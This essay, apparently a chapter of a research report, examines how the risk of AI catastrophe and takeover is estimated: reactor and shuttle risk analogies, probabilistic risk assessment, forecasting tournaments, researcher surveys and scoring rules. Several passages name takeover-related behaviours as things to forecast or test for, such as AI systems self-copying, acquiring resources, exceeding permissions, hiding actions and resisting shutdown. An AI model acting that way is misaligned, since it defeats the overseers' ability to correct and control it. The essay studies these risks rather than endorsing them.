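A later safety study, of the Large Hadron Collider, handled the problem more sensibly. Its two physicists gave several separate reasons why microscopic black holes would be harmless, so that if one failed, another would still apply. They gave no probability of disaster in the paper, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of them spoke at a conference of probabilities below 1 in 10^40. No human argument can justify that much confidence in its conclusion, even if the conclusion is true.

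For AI, correcting for a possible flaw in the argument can raise or lower the estimate considerably. Ord and colleagues say that the correction makes little difference when the estimate is already high, and might turn 10% into 10.001%. That is true if the argument is very probably sound, but it is hard to be that confident about a chain of guesses like Carlsmith's. With an even chance of a serious flaw in his reasoning, his 5% estimate would fall to 3% if the risk given a flaw were 1%, and rise to 12.5% if it were 20%.

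Very low estimates of AI risk, like those in physics, are more vulnerable to errors in the reasoning behind them. If there is a 1% chance that Thorstad's reasons for his 0.00002% estimate are wrong, and the risk would then be 5%, the total risk rises to 0.05%, 2,500 times his estimate. The same reasoning moderates extreme pessimism. Someone who gives a 99.9% chance of doom but admits a 1% chance of being badly wrong, with even odds of survival in that case, should put humanity's chance of survival at 0.6% instead of 0.1%.

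Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay for AI as Normal Technology that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, so any forecaster who corrects for that possibility must be guessing. They are right, but the same is true of risk estimates for colliders and asteroids. The guess matters less there because other people can repeat the calculations, test the theories and reach the same answer by a different method.

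### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

AI systems are machines that people design and operate, so engineered systems are a closer comparison than asteroids. The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, was the most influential attempt to calculate the risk of a disaster from such a system. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe it as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. An event tree starts with an initial fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and traces it back to combinations of broken parts and human errors.

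Engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown from how often pumps and valves fail, even if no reactor like theirs has ever melted down. The main risk of error is that failures may be connected. Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, and each fails to start once in a thousand attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that both pumps fail is one in a million. But if a tenth of those failures come from a flood or power cut that disables both pumps, the chance is about one in 10,000. An estimate that assumed independence would then be a hundred times too low, even if each pump's failure rate had been measured correctly.

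Critics attacked the study at once, and the commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In 1978 the Lewis group reported that it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed the error bounds were "greatly understated". The group also thought the general method was sound and that regulators should use it more. Both findings matter for AI. Experts had analysed a complicated machine part by part, with measurements for many of the parts, and still claimed to know the total risk much more exactly than they did. Yet engineers had learned from the study which failures were most worth preventing.

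The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 made the subject urgent. That year the commission began to analyse how close incidents at working reactors had come to damaging the core, as the Lewis group had recommended. Analysts could then compare their trees with what pumps, valves and operators actually did, and add combinations of failures they had missed. Reactor risk estimates still depend partly on judgement, but engineers have had decades of small failures to help correct them.

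NASA's managers ignored such a record when they estimated the risk of flying the Space Shuttle. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

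Earlier rocket flights provided a reasonable reference class. The range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 of them and found that about 1 in 25 had failed. Feynman thought that special care might reduce this to below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. The later record supports him. The shuttle flew 110 more times after Challenger, with one loss, Columbia, in 2003. The chance of at least one loss in those flights would be 67% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and about 0.1% if it was 1 in 100,000.

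The engineers were much closer to the truth, even without a large trial of the shuttle itself. The philosopher Huw Price applies this point to AI in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). The engineers did have test firings, damaged parts from earlier flights and a long history of other rockets. A thousandfold disagreement therefore doesn't show that every estimate in the range is equally worthless. Anyone who uses this example to support an AI estimate needs to say what evidence about AI corresponds to the damaged parts.

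### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Several groups are now trying to adapt the reactor engineers' methods, known as probabilistic risk assessment, to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) provides a workbook. Assessors review an AI system's abilities, knowledge and access to the outside world, and write scenarios in which each might lead to harm. They trace every scenario step by step from the system to its effects on society, then assign it one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels. A table converts each pair of levels into a risk score from 0 to 9.

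The likelihood levels are broad bands of odds, because Wisakanto and colleagues think exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be falsely precise. Assessors can use evidence from tests. If testers get past a system's safety filter in 30% of attempts, for example, assessors can treat that result as partial support for their estimate of one step in a misuse scenario. For steps that involve society, they will usually have to rely on structured expert judgement, informed by historical comparisons where there are any. The workbook requires them to record their evidence and assumptions so that others can challenge them.

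This is an improvement on an unexplained 10%, but a broad band can be as wrong as an exact number if the judgement behind it is poor. The scoring rules also push the results upward. When assessors still disagree after discussion, the final score uses the highest estimate, and the summary for each group of risks reports only its worst scenario. A cautious safety inspector might want that, but adding assessors or scenarios can then raise the score even if the AI system is no more dangerous, so the score is not a best estimate.

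Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on modelling the risks of AI, and they acknowledge several difficulties. Most current models treat their steps as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. A model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that might be connected, and there is little evidence about any of them. Participants also thought that many models give only a lower limit on the risk, because they cover a small selection of the ways things could go wrong. This bias runs in the opposite direction to the one in the workbook, and nobody knows how large either is.

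Some researchers have tried to make up for the shortage of human experts by using language models in their place. Jackson and colleagues see promise in this but warn that it is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose danger is being assessed. Reactor safety studies don't have this problem, since their estimates don't come from reactors.

The history of reactor safety supports efforts to model AI risk up to a point. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was badly overconfident, but it set out its reasoning, so the Lewis group could identify what was wrong and later analysts could improve it. Models of AI risk might improve in the same way if developers reported failures and near misses in enough detail. According to Jackson and colleagues, the records are currently poor even for cyberattacks, where analysts at least share a standard list of the steps an attacker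 takes. There is no such list for loss of control.

Other differences would remain even with better records. A pump works in much the same way from one year to the next, and engineers can test it apart from the rest of the reactor. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can yet divide a modern AI system into parts with known failure rates, and that the system may fail in ways its designers never considered. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. A failure rate measured on one version might be of little use in predicting the next version's.

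Ord and colleagues suggest testing a model of a rare catastrophe by checking its predictions of smaller, more common accidents of the same kind. Analysts could apply this test now by using a model of AI takeover to predict how often AI systems will exceed their permissions, hide what they have done or resist being shut down during the next year. Badly wrong predictions would be a good reason to reject the model. Even if the predictions were accurate, analysts would still have to show how the risk of a takeover follows from the rate of small incidents. Astronomers can make that step for asteroids because they understand how size and frequency are related and can observe the large ones directly, but no one has found a comparable relation for AI.

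## Asking experts and forecasters for a number

When analysts have neither a record of past failures nor a tested model, they can still ask well-informed people for probability estimates. Most quoted figures for AI risk come from this method. The answers depend heavily on whom the researchers ask and how they word the question.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute made one of the most thorough attempts to get such estimates in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various hazards. Only about 30 of the experts counted as AI experts, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. Over four stages, participants refined their forecasts in teams and explained their reasoning, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations.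 Because it couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, it rewarded participants on the distant questions for predicting one another's forecasts.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
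| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

All of these figures are medians. The 3% for extinction by 2100 comes from 29 AI experts, who disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more. Three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

Neither event is the same as an AI takeover, since AI systems could take permanent control without killing many people.

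The teams argued mainly about whether anyone would build sufficiently advanced AI in time, and how it could kill so many people. Forecasters with low estimates pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. Others replied that an AI might cause extinction as a side effect, for example by removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metals corroding. The teams also disagreed about whether people would put AI in charge of critical systems because it was efficient or refuse because it was dangerous, and about whether regulation would work.

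These arguments are reasonable, but they don't lead to particular numbers. The difficulty of reaching everyone in the Sahara is a reason to lower an estimate of extinction risk, but participants had to decide for themselves whether to write 3%, 0.38% or 0.03%.

Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' therefore fell from about nine to six. The comparison is rough because the later question covered extinction from any cause.

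Scott Alexander explained in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that the organizers had expected the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to produce a consensus, but none emerged. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence as coherent reasoners, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to embarrass them with the result. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried the other participants were.

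This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. People who mostly talk to others who share their worries would also overestimate how common those worries are, whether or not they reason badly. Two people with coherent beliefs can also keep very different estimates if they hear no strong new evidence. But they can't easily ignore the disagreement itself. If a well-informed colleague gives a figure a tenth as high as mine, I should usually move a little towards it unless I have some reason to think my judgement is better, and most participants apparently thought they had such a reason.

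A person's estimate of the risk from AI may also reflect a general tendency to expect disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for others. The experts were also more pessimistic than the superforecasters about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, though the difference was largest for AI.

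### A change of format

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates who were not part of the tournament. It first asked them for percentages. Later it asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". This time it gave them ten examples of probabilities, including the chance of tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn becomes a US president (1 in 10 million).

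| Event by 2100 | Median answer as a percentage | Median answer as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million |

For AI, the second answer is 600,000 times smaller than the first. AI had not become any safer between the two surveys, so the difference must have come mostly from how the institute asked the question.

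The study switched from percentages to odds and added examples of rare events at the same time, so it can't show which change mattered more. A person who thinks extinction is very unlikely, and who is used to seeing percentages in election forecasts, may write 1% or 2%. Writing 1 in 30 million as a percentage takes five zeros after the decimal point (0.0000033%), which few people would think of doing. But the examples may also have pulled the answers down, because many people would place extinction near the rarest event on the list. To separate the two effects, researchers would need four groups, so that percentages and odds were each tested with and without the examples.

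The smaller answer is probably not what people really believe, because 1 in 15 million is hard to accept as an estimate of extinction from every cause. The superforecasters put extinction from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at 0.0043% by 2100, or about 1 in 23,000. That is roughly 650 times the public's figure for all causes. More likely, most respondents believed something like "it probably won't happen" and had no definite number in mind until the survey required one.

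The public's estimate of 2% is a clear case of pseudo-precision, because a different question would have produced a figure hundreds of thousands of times lower. A newspaper that reported the 2% would wrongly suggest that people had considered 1% and 4% and rejected them. Replacing the figure with "unlikely" would lose almost no information.

The result may not carry over to the tournament. The superforecasters were used to small probabilities, as their one in a million for extinction by 2030 suggests, and many AI experts had settled on a figure before anyone asked them. Both groups should be less sensitive to the format. But the follow-up covered only the public, and an effect a thousand times weaker would still turn 3% into 0.005%. Until someone runs the same comparison on experts, we won't know how much their 3% depends on being asked for a percentage.

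### Why the two sides still disagreed

The participants may have failed to agree because they hadn't talked enough. Alexander suspected that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that they had too many other questions to discuss. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this explanation in a follow-up study in April and May 2023, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

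They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven concerned people, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, suggested many of the concerned participants. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31 hours. The sceptics read material on AI risk and questioned specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarize each other's views.

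The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Participants could summarize the opposing arguments well, so a simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap between the groups.

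One of the six moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or as a collapse in which the population stays below a million or the world economy stays tiny for at least a million years, so a takeover could happen without one. The 20% and the 0.12% are therefore not estimates of takeover either.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Together they produced about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four.

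To judge a crux, the researchers needed each person's probability that the event would happen and their probability of catastrophe if it did. They could then calculate the gap between two people's probabilities of catastrophe after each possible answer, and average the gaps, weighted by how likely each answer was. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

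The question mattered to the two sides for different reasons. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. Concerned participants said they would be reassured if several more years passed without one. Otherwise the two sides mostly wanted different evidence, so settling one side's questions would often leave the other side's estimates unchanged. The questions expected to change the concerned group's estimates most were about whether researchers could align AI systems with human aims, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power.

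The 5% depends on people correctly predicting how they would react to future news, which is hard. It means that the questions they found, with answers due by 2030, can't be expected to settle much, but the other 95% of the disagreement may still be rational.

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to different views of the longer term. Both groups expected AI to exceed people at nearly all economically important mental tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

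Their views about the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. These estimates cover a much wider set of outcomes, and nobody has any record of forecasting a thousand years ahead. But they do show that "sceptic" is a misleading name for some of these people, one of whom said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

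The deepest differences had little to do with AI in particular. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, on most continents. These are two possible reference classes for estimating from past cases, so asking experts doesn't avoid the problem of choosing one. It leaves the choice to the experts, who make it privately and then give a number. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with many steps than the sceptics did.

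Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. That is sensible if the peers would change only in response to good evidence. But if everyone is waiting for everyone else, a whole group can hold a view for longer than the evidence justifies.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The tournament and its follow-up involved small groups who spent many hours on the questions. Surveys reach far more people, but each person gives the questions much less thought. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes the survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, as the largest of its kind.

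For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those it invited. It randomly assigned three versions of the extinction question. The first asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. The median was also 5% for the version that added "within the next 100 years", and 10% for the version that asked about extinction or loss of power caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI.

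That last result is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Each version of the question went to different people, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the groups were large and random, so mentioning loss of control probably made disaster easier to imagine. The difference is far smaller than the one in the public survey, but these respondents were researchers who had published in the field.

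Forecasts of when AI would match people also depended on the question's wording. Respondents to the same survey gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation, they put the even chance at 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

A response rate of 15% can hide a skewed sample. Suppose half of all researchers are worried about AI, and 20% of the worried ones answer but only 10% of the others do. The response rate would then be 15%, and two thirds of the answers would come from worried researchers. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by paying respondents and revealing little about the topic in advance. Worried researchers might also be underrepresented, if they thought a survey was a waste of time.

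### Familiarity and concern

Field wanted to know why experts disagree. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. He asked how familiar they were with four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, including instrumental convergence and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors). He also asked whether they agreed with nine statements about AI.

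Most respondents (77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also thought such risks were generally overstated. Many didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. For instrumental convergence, 63% had never heard the term or had only heard of it. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well.)

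People who knew the safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that the risks are overstated was −0.23. Field concludes that lack of familiarity "strongly correlated" with lower concern, which is too strong, because a correlation of −0.23 means that one answer accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

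Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but his data fit the opposite explanation just as well. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, while people who find the basic idea unconvincing have little reason to learn its terms. Knowing the vocabulary of astrology probably also correlates with believing in it, but that doesn't show that astronomers reject astrology because they haven't read enough about it. The worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with machine learning, so a sceptic could argue by the same reasoning that they worry because they don't know how the systems work.

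The sample makes the correlation harder to interpret. About ten respondents were AI safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the fellowship programme that supported the survey. They knew the terms and strongly disagreed that the risks were overstated, so they may account for much of the correlation.

A randomized experiment could show whether learning the arguments makes people more worried. Field included a small one in his survey, randomly assigning respondents to read one of four short passages. Three warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. People's opinions changed little, whichever passage they read. But a five-minute reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey.

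The study by Rosenberg and colleagues is more informative here, although it had no control group. The sceptics in it typically spent 80 hours on the subject and learned to state the case for concern, yet their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. This is fairly good evidence that people like them aren't sceptical because the subject is unfamiliar, though unfamiliarity may still explain the views of researchers who have never looked into the question.

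### When averaging helps

When people disagree, averaging their answers often works very well for ordinary forecasts. Suppose many people predict a party's share of the vote, and each is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, some will guess too high and others too low, and most of the errors will cancel. But averaging doesn't remove any error they share, however many people answer.

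With n people, a typical individual error of s and a correlation of r between any two people's errors, the typical error of the average is

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

| Number of people | Independent errors (r = 0) | Some shared error (r = 0.2) | Much shared error (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| 25 | 2 points | 4.8 points | 7.2 points |
| 100 | 1 point | 4.6 points | 7.1 points |
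| 10,000 | 0.1 points | 4.5 points | 7.1 points |

When people share much of the same error, surveying 10,000 of them instead of 25 barely improves the accuracy of the average. It does make the average more stable from one survey to the next, so the result looks more reliable than it is. If the institute had asked a million graduates for percentages, the median would probably still have been close to 2%, because the format would have affected all of them.

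Forecasts about AI have several likely sources of shared error. Many safety researchers learned the subject from the same few writers. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so all forecasters lack the same evidence. If today's AI systems are a poor guide to future ones, they could mislead both optimists and pessimists.

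Averaging across the two camps might cancel some of these errors, but the result then depends partly on the organizers' choices. At the end of the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics' estimates ran from 0.0001% to 2%, and the concerned group's from 2.4% to 55%. The mean of all 22 estimates was about 12%. The median was about 2.2%, halfway between the highest sceptic estimate and the lowest estimate in the concerned group. Neither figure represents a common view among the participants. Both also depend on the decision to invite eleven people from each side, and doubling the number of concerned participants would have raised the mean to about 16%.

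### What the disagreement proves

After months of discussion, two groups of capable people gave median probabilities of extinction that differed by a factor of eight, and the smaller groups in the follow-up differed by a factor of more than 150. Disagreement this wide shows that elicitation doesn't yet measure the risk of an AI catastrophe the way a thermometer measures temperature, since two good thermometers in the same room give nearly the same reading. Anyone who quotes "what experts think" should therefore say which experts and what question they answered.

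One side may still be much closer to the truth, as NASA's engineers were about the risk of the Space Shuttle. The disagreement is not a reason to choose a low estimate or a middle one. An estimate of 2% is far too high if the sceptics are right and far too low if the concerned group is right.

People who disagree about the probability can also agree about what to do. After debating AI, nuclear war and other hazards, the tournament's participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce existential risks. According to Hadshar, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of the risks.

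A better forecasting record would give readers a reason to trust one group's numbers over the other's, but so far neither group has a better record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall on the tournament's 38 short-range questions that had answers by mid-2025.

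## Whether anyone's skill at such forecasts can be checked

Comparing two groups' records requires scoring each forecast. The two most common scoring rules use f, the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and under both a lower score is better. The Brier score is (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, or log score, is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't.

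| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 1 in a million | 1.00 | almost 0 | 13.82 | 0.000001 |

Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. A woman who thinks an event has a 70% chance can expect a Brier score of 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 90% and 0.30 if she says 100%. A cruder rule that used the distance between forecast and outcome as the score would give her an expected 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would gain by pretending to be certain.

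A track record is an average of such scores over many questions. The average means little on its own, because someone who forecasts only sunrises will score very well. GJ Open, a public forecasting site, deals with this by comparing people who answer the same questions. According to GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, its leaderboards rank forecasters by how much more accurate they were than the crowd. Such comparisons can reveal a difference in skill within months. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports four quarterly contests, from mid-2024 to mid-2025, between professional forecasters and a team of the best forecasting bots. The professionals scored better every time, and in three of the four quarters the gap was too large to explain easily by luck.

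### Two forecasters and a 1% floor

Skill at ordinary forecasts can be measured. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at estimating tail risks cannot be, because a forecaster could overestimate such risks for a lifetime without anyone being able to tell from the scores.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F reports it exactly, but G never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a true chance of one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better record under the log score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

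G's floor, ε, is 1%. The floor affects only a fraction ε of the events and lowers G's score only slightly on those, so G's average log score is worse than F's by an amount on the order of ε². With the Brier score, the difference is on the order of ε³. Individual scores also vary by luck, with a variance that Narayanan and Kapoor put at about 0.1. The number of forecasts needed to detect a small difference grows with one over its square, which gives 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor ignore constant factors. Including them raises the log figure to about two billion, so the difference is, if anything, harder to detect than they say.

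But they assume that F and G forecast different events. Most of the luck then comes from which questions each one gets, as when two golfers play different courses. If F and G answer the same questions, they give identical answers to 99% of them, and those questions don't affect the difference between their scores.

The remaining questions have a true probability p below ε. If the event doesn't happen, G's log score is worse than F's by about ε − p. If it does happen, G's is better by ln(ε/p). G's expected disadvantage on one question is therefore about

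(ε − p) − p × ln(ε/p)

When p is spread evenly between 0 and ε, the first part averages ε/2 and the second averages ε/4, so the mean difference is ε/4. Almost all the variance comes from the rare occasions when the event happens. The variance is about p × ln(ε/p)², which also averages ε/4.

After n such questions, F's expected lead is nε/4, with a standard deviation of √(nε/4). On a normal approximation, F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations. That requires nε/4 to reach 1.645², or about 2.7, so n must be about 10.8/ε, or 1,100. If the questions cover all probabilities, only one in a hundred is useful, and the number needed rises to about 10.8/ε², or 108,000. The same method works for the Brier score.

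| Forecasts needed from each forecaster | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events (Narayanan and Kapoor) | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| Same events, all probabilities | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| Same events, all with true probability below 1% | about 1,100 | about 810 |

The approximation is rough because only about five of the 1,100 events would happen, but it still shows that the figures of a hundred million and a trillion depend on giving the two forecasters different questions.

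Larger errors are easier to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and is right, about three should happen, and the chance that none does is about 5% (0.99^300). If the true chances are one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, so 300 questions will be enough to cast serious doubt on the 1%.

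Organizers would still have trouble running such a test. They don't know the true probabilities, so they would need a separate panel to pick events that look very unlikely. The events would also have to be unrelated, since fifty questions about one war provide little more evidence than one. These difficulties help explain why few people have a record on rare events, but they don't make it impossible to build one.

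Narayanan and Kapoor also think the log score pushes uncertain forecasters towards high estimates, because anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. They say the rational response is to report the higher end of one's range, though their footnote acknowledges that reporting the mean gives the best expected score. A forecaster who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% does best by saying 0.37%, and would do worse by saying 1%. The mean is well above the middle value of 0.1%, but it isn't an exaggeration, because 0.37% is also the probability she should use to decide whether a bet on the event is fair.

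### Whether the skill carries over

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other subjects, such as earthquakes, coups and bankruptcies, is not a reason to trust their forecast of an AI takeover. They imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The election record is no reason to take the alien prediction more seriously.

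How much we can learn from F's record depends on why G went wrong. Many people in the public survey seemed reluctant to give probabilities below 1%. If G never does so for anything, then G's 1% for takeover probably comes from the same habit and should be marked down. But if G's figure rests on an argument about how AI systems acquire goals, a poor record on earthquakes does little to refute it. A record on rare events can reveal bad habits with small numbers, but it can't show who understands superintelligence, which is mostly what the dispute about takeover is about.

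### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

Another problem is that nobody can score long-range forecasts for decades. To avoid the wait, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing forecasters with good records into separate groups and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, explains the hope that forecasters who expect each other to aim for accuracy will converge on the most accurate answer.

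Reciprocal scoring did well in a randomized test. In June 2021, 1,284 people answered ten questions on topics such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of the month. One group could win money for a good Brier score, the reciprocal scoring group could win it for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win it only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the Brier group.

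The test used questions with answers less than four weeks away, on which people could look up plenty of data. On such questions, predicting what a superforecaster will say about the price of oil is nearly the same task as predicting the price. The two tasks differ more when evidence is scarce. For example, a person who believes the risk of extinction from AI is 10%, but expects the other group's median to be 0.4%, will maximize her prize by writing 0.4%.

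Karger and colleagues recognize that forecasters might agree on a bad answer. In their example, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all write 0 without effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If two of them choose one of these answers, the third loses the prize by giving a different one.

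The proposed remedy is to include at least one person who the others know will always do the serious work. It assumes that everyone who works hard expects other hard workers to reach the same answer. That assumption is doubtful for AI risk, because the tournament's two groups still disagreed widely after months of work.

Their mathematical model makes a similar assumption: each forecaster receives a piece of evidence that may be too high or too low but is right on average, and extra effort makes it more precise. If everyone's evidence were too high by the same amount, extra effort would bring their forecasts closer to one another but not to the truth. Reciprocal scoring can reward people for gathering evidence, but it cannot penalize an error they share.

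Narayanan and Kapoor point out a further difficulty with a second tournament. The medians from 2022 are now public, so participants who wanted to match one another could start from those figures and adjust them slightly. The forecasts might then converge even though nobody had learned anything.

Some of the method's inventors acknowledge the limits of tournaments. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". They argue that better forecasts would be very valuable even if the improvement extended only one to five years ahead.

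### The first results

*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
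|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The likelihood ratios for the four outcomes range from about 2 to 4 in the experts' favour. Their product is about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better if the outcomes were independent. But all four depended on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

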